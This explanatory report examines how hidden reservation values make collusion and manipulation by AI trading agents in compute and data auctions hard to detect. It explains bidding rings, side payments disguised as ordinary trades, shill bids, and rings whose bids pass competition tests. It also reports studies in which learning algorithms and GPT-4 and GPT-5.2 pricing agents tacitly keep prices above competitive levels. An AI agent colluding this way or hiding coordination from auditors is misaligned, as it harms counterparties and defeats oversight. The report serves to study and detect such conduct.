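# Detecting collusion and manipulation by AI agents that trade compute and data under hidden limits

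## What do AI agents trade on compute and data markets, and which limits are hidden?

Every developer of artificial intelligence needs compute and data, and many buy them from others. Compute is processing time, mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips in somebody else's data centre. It is usually measured in GPU-hours (one chip for one hour). Data covers text, images, records and measurements, sold as a file or as continuing access to a source. Buyers and sellers can leave part of the bargaining to a trading agent, which is software that bids, sets prices or negotiates for a principal (the person or organisation whose money is at stake). Some trading agents are language models. Others are learning algorithms that adjust their bids by trial and error, and the simplest follow a fixed rule that an engineer wrote.

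Every principal has a limit, which economists call a reservation value. It is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. A laboratory with a training run due on Friday may pay up to $3.00 for a GPU-hour, while a student with a hobby project may pay no more than $2.10. The seller sees only their bids. Buyers have an honest reason to hide their limits, since a seller who knew about the $3.00 would ask for $2.99. But the same secrecy makes it harder to detect an agent that bids low because it has an arrangement with a rival.

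### Auctions, and an example with three bidders

Suppose a provider offers one GPU-hour and three buyers' agents are trying to buy it. Agent A has a limit of $3.00, agent B of $2.80 and agent C of $2.10, and each has access only to its own limit.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three agents bid their limits, A wins and pays $2.80, which leaves its principal a gain of $0.20. A cannot do better on its own, because any bid above $2.80 wins at the same price and any bid below $2.80 loses the hour to B. Bidding above its limit would not help either. If B's limit were $3.20, A could win only by paying $3.20 for something worth $3.00 to its principal. Economists call this format truthful because bidding one's true limit is the best choice whatever the others do. The result holds for a single sale in which each bidder acts alone.

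In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder that bids its full limit makes no profit, so bidders bid below their limits, which is called bid shading. How far below depends on what they believe about their rivals. In the textbook case, each of *n* bidders believes that the others' limits are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some common maximum, and the equilibrium bid is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the bidder's limit, or two-thirds with three bidders.

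| Agent | Limit | Bid in a second-price auction | Bid in a first-price auction (textbook case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| B | $2.80 | $2.80 | $1.87 |
| C | $2.10 | $2.10 | $1.40 |

A wins again and pays $2.00. The $0.80 difference from the second-price auction is specific to these three limits. In the textbook case, the two formats bring in the same average price across all the limits the bidders might have had. The last column matters more for detecting misconduct, because it shows all three agents bidding a third below their limits without doing anything wrong.

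The seller can set a reserve price, below which it will not sell, and either publish it or keep it secret. In the second-price auction, a reserve of $2.50 changes nothing because B's bid already sets a higher price. A reserve of $2.90 raises A's payment to $2.90, and a reserve of $3.10 leaves the hour unsold. The reserve need not equal the seller's own limit. For example, a provider that would accept $1.00 rather than leave the chip idle may well set its reserve at $2.50 in the hope of earning more.

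A double auction takes bids from several buyers and several sellers and looks for a price at which they match. Suppose three providers join A, B and C, each with one GPU-hour to sell and with limits of $1.90, $2.40 and $2.95. Any price between $2.40 and $2.80 lets two buyers and two sellers trade and leaves out the remaining buyer and seller, who could not have agreed on a price anyway. The price chosen within that range determines how buyers and sellers split the gain, so each side has a motive to misstate its limit.

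### Where compute changes hands

Firms rent GPUs from cloud companies and smaller providers mostly without any auction. The *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*, published in August 2026 by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading in the United States, gives the agency's preliminary understanding of this market. It describes a fragmented market where prices form mainly in opaque deals between two parties and vary dramatically with the provider, the region and the structure of the contract. These private deals carry most of the economic value. The CFTC cited an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi that the chips installed at the end of 2025 yield services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. The range is probably this wide partly because so little of the market can be observed.

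Idle GPU-hours also cannot be stored and sold later, and the CFTC pointed to electricity as an earlier commodity with the same property. A provider's limit, the lowest price it will accept, therefore changes as the rental time approaches. It may be high a month ahead, when a better customer could still turn up, and close to the cost of power an hour ahead. An outsider who sees one rental at $3.00 and another at $1.50 cannot tell from the prices alone whether the second buyer bargained well, bought late or colluded with someone.

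Google already runs an internal market in which software bids. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses it to allocate chips for training machine-learning models among its own teams. Google's administrators assign each business unit a market weight, which fixes its total purchasing power, and each unit's administrators give their teams a steady income of internal credits to spend. If a business unit has weight *W* and issues credits at rate *C*, each credit is worth *W*/*C* in the common market. A unit that issues credits twice as fast therefore halves the value of each one and gains no advantage over other units.

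An engineer who wants chips submits a job to the team's priority queue, as before. An automated bidder works down the queue, estimates each job's cost and uses the team's balance, income and settings to set one bid for each type of chip. The bid is the total number of credits the team will spend in that round, not a price per chip. About once a minute, the system computes the price at which demand meets supply, and each team receives the smaller of the number of chips it needs and the number its bid can buy. For example, if there are 100 chips and one team bids 600 credits and wants 80 chips while another bids 300 and wants 60, the price settles at 9 credits per chip and the teams get about 67 and 33 chips.

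The hidden limit is a setting that Google calls a limit order, the maximum price a user will pay for a given job. In the simplified model that Sivan and colleagues analyse, a team drops out once the price passes its limit. If the second team in the example sets a limit of 8 credits, the price falls from 9 to 8, the first team gets 75 chips and the second gets 25. The price falls by the same amount whether the chips are really worth 8 credits to that team or it chose 8 to push the price down. In practice, most users leave the bidding settings at their defaults, so for many jobs no one has deliberately chosen a limit.

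The marketplace allocates several hundred thousand chips, a double-digit percentage of Google's machine-learning fleet, and has several thousand users a day. For one popular chip type, 93% of the chips in the marketplace were in use on average, against 75% in a pool of similar size that administrators divided up by the old method. Google's own staff made that comparison, and the two pools may differ in other respects, so it is decent evidence that the market works but weaker evidence of how much it improves on the old method.

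Two design features are relevant to misconduct. A team may bid an amount only if it could sustain that rate of spending for the next 120 minutes, a rule that Google introduced to steady prices and prevent abuse. The system also stores the inputs and outputs of every round, so engineers can replay any past round exactly. The mathematical guarantees are less helpful, because Sivan and colleagues assume that no single team can noticeably affect the price when they prove that the market is efficient. Their proof therefore doesn't cover a large team, or several teams together, trying to move the price.

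Researchers have also proposed markets in which AI agents bid for work. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses an "agentic market" in which AI agents bid at auction for the right to answer a user's prompt. The winner pays its bid to the platform, produces the answer and collects a reward that depends on quality. An agent's limit is the reward it expects minus the cost of computing the answer. If it expects 5 cents and the computation costs 2 cents, it should bid no more than 3 cents.

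The agent supplies a service but bids as a buyer, and it can only estimate its own limit, because neither the quality nor the cost is certain until the answer exists. A rival, the platform or an auditor would have to infer that estimate. Trivedi and colleagues' theory concerns how much value is lost when agents shade their bids. They tested it on simulated bidders built from a dataset of language models' performance on many prompts, not on bids from a live market.

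### Compute futures: planned, and still waiting

A futures contract sets a price today for a trade that settles later. Compute futures would let a firm that must rent chips next spring protect itself against a rise in rental prices. They would also provide a public price for compute, which the rental market mostly lacks.

In August 2026 CME Group (2026), the largest American futures exchange operator, announced two such contracts for 5 October, subject to regulatory review. One would track the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100 chip and the other that of the newer B200, using indexes from the data company Silicon Data. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* sets each contract at 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for about a month, with monthly contracts reaching three years ahead. The contracts settle in cash. If a firm buys at $2.50 an hour and the index settles at $3.00, it receives 50 cents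 for each of the 730 hours, or $365, which offsets the higher rent it pays for chips.

Trading did not begin on 5 October. Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* reports that the CFTC had extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, because the contracts raise novel and complex questions. By late October the regulator had more than 100 responses to its request for comment, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). On 4 November CME wrote to the CFTC and agreed to a further delay of 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), a Chinese report of 11 November that relays the *Financial Times* and *The Information*. It puts the first trades in early 2027 at the soonest. The regulator worried mainly that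 rental prices were opaque and that a few dominant suppliers could manipulate them.

Online marketplaces already sell compute for immediate use, as 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫* notes. Products linked to compute prices may also be trading already. In August, CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, complained of the long review when the prediction market Kalshi "already offers similar product", as Bautzer (2026) summarises it in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*. However, the November reports list Kalshi among the firms that have only announced plans. The two accounts may refer to different products.

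### How data differs from compute

Unlike a GPU-hour, which only one agent can use, a dataset can be sold again, and a second copy costs the seller almost nothing. Suppose A, B and C from the example want copies of a dataset, with the same limits as before, and the seller will supply all three. No bid loses, so an auction that charges the highest losing bid raises nothing. To earn money, the seller has to limit the number of copies or set a price. At $2.10 it sells three copies for a total of $6.30, at $2.80 it sells two for $5.60, and at $3.00 it sells one for $3.00.

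Copying also makes it harder to work out a data seller's limit, the lowest price it should accept. A compute provider can at least work out its power bill and what the next customer would have paid. A data owner's limit depends on whether the buyer will resell the data and whether other buyers will pay less once a competitor has it, so two honest owners of similar data could arrive at very different limits.

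Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have little reason to pay for it, as the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can learn most of what it needs to know about a chip from its model number, though location and networking also matter. It learns much less from a description of a dataset, because half the records may duplicate what it already holds. A buyer's agent may therefore bid low simply because it is uncertain, raise its bid after looking at a sample, and refuse the same data a week later because another purchase has made it redundant. Compute has at least the beginnings of a reference price in indexes such as Silicon Data's, but data in general has none because it has no standard unit to quote.

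Systems that let software pay for data avoid much of this by posting a price. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol built on a long-unused web status code that means "payment required". A server responds to a request with a price, and the requesting program pays in digital currency and repeats the request. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began a private test of "pay per crawl", which lets sites charge AI companies' crawlers for each page they fetch. A crawler can include the maximum it will pay in its request, and it gets the page if the site's price is no higher. That maximum is a limit in the strict sense, and the crawler sends it to an intermediary before receiving the price.

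### How much of this trading agents do today

Google's automated bidder trades compute around the clock, but it follows fixed rules and spends internal credits, and everyone it trades for works for the same company. Software also pays for data and web access at posted prices, which leave an agent little to decide beyond whether to buy.

There is little evidence about AI agents that bid or haggle over compute on the open market. In its request for comment, the CFTC treated AI as a use for compute and did not ask about AI agents as traders. Preparations for futures trading also look conventional. 金融界 reports that Jump Trading has formed a dedicated team and that its competitor DRW plans to use three. Such firms may automate much of their trading, but nothing in these plans calls for language models to bid for outside principals. The prompt auctions are still proposals with simulated bidders.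 Researchers have learned how language models bid mostly from simulations and laboratory experiments, and most of what economists know about catching dishonest bidders comes from studying humans.

### Collusion and manipulation

Collusion and manipulation can both distort these markets, but only collusion needs more than one party. Collusion is coordination among traders who should compete, at the expense of the other side of the market. Suppose B agrees to stay out of the second-price auction. A still wins but pays C's bid of $2.10 instead of $2.80, so the provider loses $0.70, which A and B can divide between them. Bidders who coordinate in this way form a bidding ring. If their bids produce the same result without any message or agreement, economists call this tacit collusion. It matters for learning algorithms because they can do it without anyone instructing them to.

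One party can manipulate a market alone. The provider might bid $2.95 under another name, which is called a shill bid, and A would then pay $2.95. Because A's limit is hidden, the provider risks bidding too high. A shill bid of $3.05 would win the auction and leave the provider with its hour unsold. A buyer can also bid under extra identities or probe a seller with offers to learn its limit, and a large trader may be able to push a price index up or down.

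Collusion involves a relation between traders, so the evidence may lie in how their bids move together or in what their agents wrote to each other. For manipulation by a single party, account ownership and the order in which bids arrived are often better leads. The bids alone may not show which of the two has happened. If traders A and B belong to the same principal, B's failure to bid looks exactly as it would in a ring, even though only one party is involved.

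## Why do hidden limits make collusion and manipulation hard to prove?

Each bid depends on the bidder's limit and on how the bidder behaves, and an outsider sees neither. An agent that bids $1.00 for a GPU-hour may have a limit of $2.00 and be competing normally, or it may have a limit of $4.00 and be colluding with its rival to keep the price down. Economists call this an identification problem. More data of the same kind does not solve it, because both explanations would still fit however precisely the distribution of bids was measured.

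### Recovering limits from competitive bids

If an observer assumes that bidders compete, the bids and the number of bidders are enough to work out the distribution of the bidders' limits, whatever its shape. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) showed this in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* for independent private values, which means that each bidder knows its own limit and that one bidder's limit carries no information about another's.

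Suppose *n* bidders draw their limits from the same distribution. Let *G*(*b*) be the probability that any one of them bids *b* or less, and let *g*(*b*) be the density of bids at *b*, or how thickly they cluster there. A bidder with limit *v* that bids *b* keeps *v* − *b* if it wins. It wins if all *n* − 1 rivals bid less, so its expected profit is (*v* − *b*)*G*(*b*)^(*n*−1). A slightly higher bid wins more often but earns less on each win. At the most profitable bid these two effects cancel out, which gives

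*v* = *b* + *G*(*b*) / ((*n* − 1)*g*(*b*)).

The second term on the right is the amount of bid shading. It is large where rival bids are sparse, because an extra cent then rarely changes who wins, and it shrinks as the number of rivals grows. In the method of Guerre and colleagues, an analyst first estimates *G* and *g* from the recorded bids and then uses the formula to turn each bid into an estimated limit.

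With three bidders whose bids are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, *G*/*g* equals *b*, so the formula reduces to *v* = 1.5*b*. In the earlier example, this gives the true limits of $3.00 for agent A, which bid $2.00 in the first-price auction, and $2.10 for agent C, which bid $1.40.

The online textbook chapter *Structural Models of Auctions* tests the method on 4,000 simulated auctions, each with five bidders whose limits fall between 0 and 1. After trimming 2% of the bids at each end, where the density estimate is unreliable, the median recovered limit is 0.499, against a true median of 0.502. The 90th percentile is 0.887, against a true value of 0.883. But the simulated bidders followed the competitive formula exactly, so the test shows only that the method works when its main assumption is true.

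### A ring whose bids look competitive

Suppose two bidders each have a limit drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If they compete, each bids half its limit. The higher limit averages 2/3, so the seller receives 1/3 on average.

If the bidders agree to bid a quarter of their limits instead, the seller's expected revenue falls by half, to 1/6, and the bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1/4. An analyst who applies the formula finds *G*(*b*) = 4*b* and *g*(*b*) = 4, so *v* = 2*b*. The recovered limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, and the analyst concludes that two bidders with modest limits are competing, each bidding half its limit.

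Nothing else in the bids contradicts that conclusion. Under competition the recovered limits must rise with the bids, and they do. The two bidders' bids are independent, since each depends only on its own limit, and the bidder with the higher limit still wins. Any of the following combinations would produce the same bids:

| Limits lie evenly between | Each bidder bids | Seller's expected revenue | Revenue if the same bidders competed |
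|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1/2 | 1/2 of its limit (competition) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 0 and 3/4 | 1/3 of its limit (mild collusion) | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/4 of its limit (stronger collusion) | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The seller may therefore have lost nothing or half its revenue, and it cannot tell which from the bids.

Hidden limits also make it hard for a ring's members to tell when one of them is cheating. A bid of 0.20 could come from a member with a limit of 0.80 that is keeping to the agreement, or from one with a limit of 0.40 that is cheating. *Collusion enforcement in repeated first-price auctions* (Zhang, 2022) analyses a ring that has to get its members to report their limits truthfully and keep them from cheating. In Zhang's model, the members report their limits before each auction, the winner pays the others afterwards, and any visible breach ends the arrangement for good. If the members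 care enough about future profits, the one with the highest limit wins at the seller's minimum price, but if they care too little, the ring gains nothing.

By that standard, the ring in the example gives up a lot of profit to hide its collusion. Two bidders with no outside competition and no reserve price could buy the item for almost nothing, yet they pay the seller 1/6 on average. A ring that faces outside competition can hide its collusion without losing any profit. *Identification and Inference in First-Price Auctions with Collusion* (Schurter, 2017) shows this with three bidders, where bidders 1 and 2 form the ring and bidder 3 is honest. Each ring member bids half its limit, which is the best bid against bidder 3 alone, even when it knows that its partner will outbid it. The member with the higher limit always places the higher bid, so the ring loses no profit. The losing member's bid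 still depends only on its own limit, so the bids are independent and a test for dependence doesn't detect the ring.

An analyst who assumes that all three compete takes the same bids to be 3/5 of the ring members' limits and concludes that those limits go up to 5/6, when they actually go up to 1. Schurter generalizes this example into a theorem that even a complete record of every bid does not identify collusion if the analyst doesn't already know who is in the ring.

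Manipulation by one party creates a similar ambiguity. In the earlier second-price auction, a provider's shill bid of $2.95 looks exactly like an honest bid from a buyer with a limit of $2.95. Marshall (2023), in *Identification in English Auctions with Shill Bidding*, studies ascending auctions, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, and shows that if the seller may be bidding, the data only place bounds on the distribution of limits. Marshall calculates these bounds for a sample of eBay auctions. An analyst can use them without knowing whether anyone placed a shill bid, but cannot use them to find out.

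### What a new bidder can reveal

An observer needs something that changes the competition without changing the limits to separate the explanations. In Schurter's example, a fourth bidder arrives with a limit anywhere between 0 and 1. The ring now has two outside rivals, so its members raise their bids from 1/2 to 2/3 of their limits. An analyst who still assumes competition takes the new bids to be 5/7 of the limits.

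| | Highest limit of bidders 1 and 2, three bidders | Highest limit of bidders 1 and 2, four bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst assumes competition | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Analyst assumes that 1 and 2 collude | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Bidder 4's arrival gave bidders 1 and 2 no reason to value the item more, so the jump from 0.83 to 0.93 is evidence against the assumption of competition. Schurter proves that this kind of variation is enough in general to identify the ring's members. From the data, the proof needs only the winning bids, the winners' identities and a change in competition that is unrelated to the limits. It assumes that limits are independent, that bidders are risk-neutral and know how strong their competition is, and that the ring leaves out at least one bidder and bids as profitably as it can against the outsiders.

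The ring that bids a quarter of its limits breaks the last two conditions. If a third bidder joined, all three could bid a third of their limits, and the formula would again return half their true limits. Members who consistently behave as if their limits were half their real size will pass any test based on the number of bidders.

A reserve price is harder for the ring to deal with. Under the competitive reading, no limit exceeds 0.50, so nobody would bid if the seller set a reserve of 0.60. A single bid at or above the reserve would disprove that reading, provided that limits hadn't risen in the meantime. The ring could stay hidden only by not bidding, and in 64% of auctions at least one member would then give up a profitable purchase. The seller could also lose sales, because honest bidders with limits below 0.60 wouldn't bid.

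Schurter applied the method to timber auctions in British Columbia, using changes in the reserve price that appeared unrelated to what the timber was worth to bidders. The tests indicated with 90% confidence that two of the most active firms both belonged to a ring, and Schurter estimated that collusion cut expected revenue by more than 1.2% at some auctions. But the two firms' bids didn't fit the assumption that they were the whole ring. They fit only when Schurter assumed that the ring included another firm, which had bid against them just once. Earlier researchers had called the evidence from the same auctions mixed.

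Schurter's test would be difficult to apply to compute because it requires changes in competition that are unrelated to bidders' limits. If a provider raises its reserve price when chips are scarce, its customers' limits are rising and more bidders are entering at the same time. Honest bidders' recovered limits could then move with the reserve price in the way the test treats as a sign of collusion. A provider could avoid this by varying its reserve price at random.

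### Ascending auctions with one honest outsider

An ascending auction removes part of the problem because honest bidders stay in until the price reaches their limits, so the price at which an honest loser drops out reveals its limit. The winner's limit stays hidden because the auction stops when the last rival leaves.

*Identifying Collusion in English Auctions* (Kaplan, Marmer and Shneyerov, 2016) shows that an analyst can recover the distributions of bidders' limits in English auctions despite collusion. The method mainly assumes that the colluding ring is efficient, meaning that its member with the highest limit does the serious bidding, and that at least one bidder is outside the ring. Without an outsider, an efficient ring always buys at the reserve price, so the price carries almost no information about limits. The method allows bidders to differ in strength and can test one bidder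 at a time, with competition as the null hypothesis.

The efficiency assumption is probably the weak point in practice. A ring that takes turns regardless of limits, or that can't control its members' bids, does not behave as the model requires. The honest outsider also has to be independent of the ring. In markets between AI agents, an apparent outsider may not be independent, because one principal can run several agents under different names.

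### An outside price

Compute often has a posted rental rate, which caps a bidder's plausible limit. Let 1 in the two-bidder example stand for $4.00, so that the bids run up to $1.00. Competing bidders would make these bids if their limits ran up to $2.00, and a ring that bids a quarter of its limits would make them if its limits ran up to $4.00. If anyone can rent the same chip for the same hour at a posted $2.50, no sensible buyer has a limit above $2.50, which rules out the ring. Milder collusion remains possible, but if limits are spread evenly from zero to $2.50, it costs the seller at most about 17 cents an hour on average, compared with 67 cents under the ring.

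An upper bound on buyers' limits mostly helps their defence, but a lower bound would count against them. If the same two agents regularly rented that chip elsewhere at $2.50 on the same afternoons, their limits were at least $2.50, and the competitive explanation of their auction bids, which requires limits of no more than $2.00, cannot be right.

A cap is more incriminating for sellers. A colluding seller wants its high price to look like the result of a high cost. But a provider looks suspicious if its prices make sense only when it would refuse anything under $3.00, yet it rents out the same idle chips elsewhere for $2.50. Sellers can pass a statistical audit by appearing to have higher costs than they do, so Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) propose in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that auditors accept only costs in a reasonable range for the industry.

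The comparison is more reliable when the two items match closely. A posted rate for the same model of chip is only a rough guide unless the provider, region, contract and start time also match.

### Dependence between bidders

Less careful rings leave evidence in the correlations between their members' bids. If bidders' limits are independent after controlling for the observable features of each sale, competitive bids should be independent too. Competitive bidders should also respond the same way to rivals with the same characteristics, so a bidder that ignores one nearby competitor but reacts to all the others is worth investigating.

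Aryal and Gabrielli (2015), in *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?*, ran both kinds of test on California highway contracts from 2002 to 2008. Of 413 bidders, 15 failed at least one test. When they took into account that ring members tend to bid in the same auctions to cover for each other, only 4 still failed. They nevertheless call it "perilous" to detect rings from bids alone.

In *Testing for collusion in asymmetric first-price auctions* (2013), Aryal and Gabrielli use tests of this kind only to shortlist suspects. They then estimate each suspect's costs twice, once assuming competition and once assuming collusion, and compare the two distributions. In their 2011 working paper of the same title, the first step pointed to collusion on California highway contracts, but the second gave no evidence of it. Schurter also objects to the second step. The same bid always implies a bigger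 profit margin under collusion than under competition, so the two sets of cost estimates will differ in the expected direction even for an innocent bidder.

Bidders who never meet in an auction can also be suspicious. *Estimating Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) considers a ring of contractors in which only the member with the lowest cost bids, so ring members never appear in the same auction. An analyst starts with all firms that never meet, then uses their bids to separate ring members from firms that never met by chance. The method assumes that all firms draw their costs independently from the same distribution. In a compute market, two agents may never meet because one needs chips in Frankfurt and the other in Ohio.

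Honest bids can also be correlated. A chip shortage raises everyone's limits at once, so an analyst who doesn't know about the shortage will just see bids rising together. Two agents that run the same bidding software may also react alike without any contact between their principals.

### Direct evidence of the limit

The strongest evidence of collusion comes from sources other than the bids. Schurter cites studies of a milk ring that raised costs for Ohio school districts by 6.5% and a stamp dealers' ring that cut sellers' revenue by 4%. In both cases, researchers could check their findings against legal testimony, which usually becomes available after the ring has collapsed.

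An investigator may be able to find a trading agent's actual limit. A human buyer's limit may exist only in the buyer's head, but Google's bidder stores a user's maximum price as a setting, and an agent's instructions may contain a figure its principal typed. In the two-bidder example, the formula gives a bid of 0.40 for a limit of 0.80, so a log showing a bid of 0.20 at that limit contradicts the formula.

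That contradiction shows that the bid was lower than competition would predict, but not why. An engineer may have written a cautious rule that bids a quarter of the limit, and two principals may have bought the same badly designed agent. The formula assumes that bidders choose their most profitable bid, and software that is still learning often does not. Evidence of coordination has to come from another source or from a pattern of forgone profits that incompetence can't explain. For example, an agent with a limit of 0.50 whose rival bids a quarter of its own limit earns 0.1875 on average by doing the same. It would earn 0.25 by bidding 0.25, which wins every time. The longer a capable agent forgoes this gain, the less plausible incompetence becomes as an explanation.

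### Why data is harder than compute

Datasets usually have no posted price, unlike GPU time. If two agents each bid $10,000 for a collection of medical images, an investigator cannot look up what a similar collection costs, so a low bid could fit a very wide range of limits.

The other sources of evidence are weaker too. Schurter's test depends on competition changing while bidders' limits stay the same. A new bidder for a GPU-hour does not change the other bidders' limits, but a new bidder for data may, because a competitor's copy can lower what a buyer will pay.

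Buyers of data are also often guessing at the same unknown quantity, such as how many of the records are accurate. The buyer with the most optimistic guess tends to win and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse, so sensible bidders lower their bids to allow for it. According to *Structural Models of Auctions*, bids alone cannot separate this caution from the ordinary practice of bidding below one's own valuation to make a profit, without further restrictions. Extra bidders make the curse worse, so honest buyers may become more cautious just when an investigator expects them to bid more aggressively. If two buyers inspected the same free sample, their bids will rise and fall together without any agreement.

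Direct evidence helps in data trades only if the agent has a limit. A principal that rents chips can usually give its agent a maximum price. A principal that buys data may instead tell its agent to pay whatever the data turns out to be worth. The agent may then revise its estimate of that value after every sample, so an investigator reading the logs must know which estimate the agent held when it bid.

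## How do trading agents collude?

The simplest way to collude is to stop bidding. In the earlier second-price auction, agents A, B and C have limits of $3.00, $2.80 and $2.10. If B doesn't bid, A pays $2.10 instead of $2.80, and the two can share the $0.70 saved. B could also make a token bid of $2.00 to appear to compete. In either case, the provider sees the same record that an honest buyer with a low limit would leave.

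### How a bidding ring learns its members' limits

A and B must first settle which of them will bid. That depends on their limits, and neither can check the other's. Suppose they agree that the one that doesn't bid gets half of what the ring saves. The saving is that member's limit minus the auction price. B then has a reason to claim a limit of $2.95, because its share would rise from $0.35 to about $0.43. A buyer with a limit of $1.00 could make the same claim and collect the same payment for staying out of an auction it would have lost anyway.

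Graham and Marshall solved this problem for second-price auctions in 1987, as Zhang recounts. The ring first holds its own auction, called a knockout, and an outsider keeps any surplus and covers any shortfall. In the standard version, the outsider pays every member the same fixed sum in advance. The members then report their limits, and only the member with the highest report bids seriously in the real auction. If that member wins for less than the second-highest report, it pays the outsider the difference.

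In the example, A pays the provider $2.10 and the outsider $0.70. The total of $2.80 is what A would have paid without a ring, so A has the same reason to report its true limit as in an honest second-price auction. A's profit from colluding comes from the fixed sum, which does not depend on its report. The ring needs the outsider because its savings vary. If C's limit were $2.90, the ring would save nothing, but its members would already have received their fixed sums.

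B also has no reason to break this agreement. A still bids its full $3.00, so to win, B would have to pay $3.00 for an hour worth $2.80 to its principal. In a first-price auction, however, A gains only by bidding low. If C bids $1.40 and A bids $1.41, B can bid $1.42 and make a profit of $1.38. The ring therefore needs some way to control its members.

According to Zhang, McAfee and McMillan worked out in 1992 how a bidding ring's control over its members affects what it can achieve in a first-price auction. If the ring can dictate bids and enforce payments between members, the member with the highest limit buys at the lowest price the seller will accept. If it can dictate only bids, its best strategy is for members to submit identical bids, so the winner is chosen at random. The price stays low, but the item often goes to a member who values it less.

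### How a ring punishes cheating

In Zhang's own model, the ring cannot control bids or payments, so its members can only threaten to go back to competing. He works out how patient the members must be when there are two bidders whose limits are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they are patient enough, the member with the higher limit buys at a price of zero and then pays the other (2*w* + 1)/6, where *w* is the loser's reported limit. With limits of 0.8 and 0.6, the winner pays 0.37 and keeps 0.43. If the loser reported 0.9 to try to get a larger payment, it would win, owe 0.43 for something worth 0.6 to it, and end up with 0.17 instead of 0.37.

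The winner is tempted to keep the payment, which can be as large as 1/2. Each member earns 1/3 per auction on average in the ring and 1/6 when they compete, so a breach costs the cheater 1/6 in every later auction. If a profit in the next auction is worth a fraction *δ* of the same profit today, those losses add up to

*δ*/(1 − *δ*) × 1/6.

At *δ* = 3/4 this equals 1/2, so no member gains by refusing to pay when *δ* is above 3/4. If *δ* is 1/2 or less, the ring gains nothing. Between 1/2 and 3/4, the members can collude only partly and sometimes have to pay the seller more than the minimum.

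An agent that bids for chips once a minute hardly discounts the next auction, so its *δ* is close to 1 as long as it expects to meet the same rivals. A principal that buys one large block of compute a year is much less able to collude. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites earlier work that lists frequent interaction among the conditions that make coordination easier, along with few participants, similar participants and transparent markets.

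Human rings have often disguised or delayed the payments. Zhang cites a North Carolina electrical contractor that won a rigged airport contract in July 1979 but did not pay the other conspirators until May 1980, after it received the final payment for the work. In Oklahoma, a construction company won four rigged highway jobs and subcontracted part of the paving to a firm that had protected its bids. A compute buyer could similarly disguise a payment as an ordinary trade by reselling some of its GPU-hours cheaply to the agent that stayed out.

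### Collusion without an agreement

Bidders who meet repeatedly can collude without messages or payments. A bidder that has just won can compensate its rivals by sitting out for a while and letting them win. The threat of retaliation can also keep bidders from cheating. Suppose two agents each have a limit of $3.00 and meet in a first-price auction every minute. If both bid $1.00 and the provider breaks ties at random, each earns $1.00 a round on average. An agent that bids $1.01 wins for certain and earns $1.99, a gain of $0.99. If its rival then bids $3.00 for five rounds, the cheater loses $5.00 in expected profit. The agents don't have to communicate the threat, because each can see how the other's bids affect its own earnings.

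Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that software can learn such behaviour by itself. They used Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps updating its estimate of what each price earns in each situation, usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the algorithms, given enough time to learn, kept prices above the competitive level with strategies that resembled rewards and punishments. The punishments faded over several rounds. Sceptics doubted that firms would use these algorithms, because the algorithms need long and costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit.

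Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found that Q-learning bidders also collude in first-price auctions. When the item was worth 1 to each of two bidders, they settled on bids of 0.3 on average. They would have earned more if both had bid 0.05, but they usually didn't. Banchio and Skrzypacz explain that the algorithms learn to avoid the lowest bids before they can coordinate on them, because against a rival that is still bidding at random, a bid of 0.5 is profitable about half the time and a bid of 0.05 only about 5% of the time. How low the price falls therefore depends partly on how the software learns, as well as on how much the bidders could gain by colluding.

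### Language models that set prices

Language models come already trained, which removes one of the sceptics' objections. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. In runs of 300 rounds, each agent set the price of a product that cost $1 to make. It saw both prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself but not send messages. Its instructions didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was software. Competing sellers would charge $1.47 in this market, and a single owner of both firms would charge $1.92.

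Fish and colleagues tried two instructions, neither of which would look suspicious to an auditor, with 21 runs of each. The agents charged more than $1.47 under both. One instruction reminded the agent that undercutting its competitor usually increases sales, and the average price over the last 50 rounds was $1.69. The other repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and it led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above $1.92.

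In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the instruction that had produced the higher prices. The average price was $1.79 and the median $1.72. So the result doesn't depend on the weaknesses of a model from 2023, although the newer agents competed in the same simplified market.

It is less clear whether rewards and punishments explain the high prices. Fish and colleagues reran a round of the simulation after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 4 cents, or 5% of the markup that a monopolist would charge. A sentence about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. This is good evidence that the notes influence the price, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes mentioned a price war.

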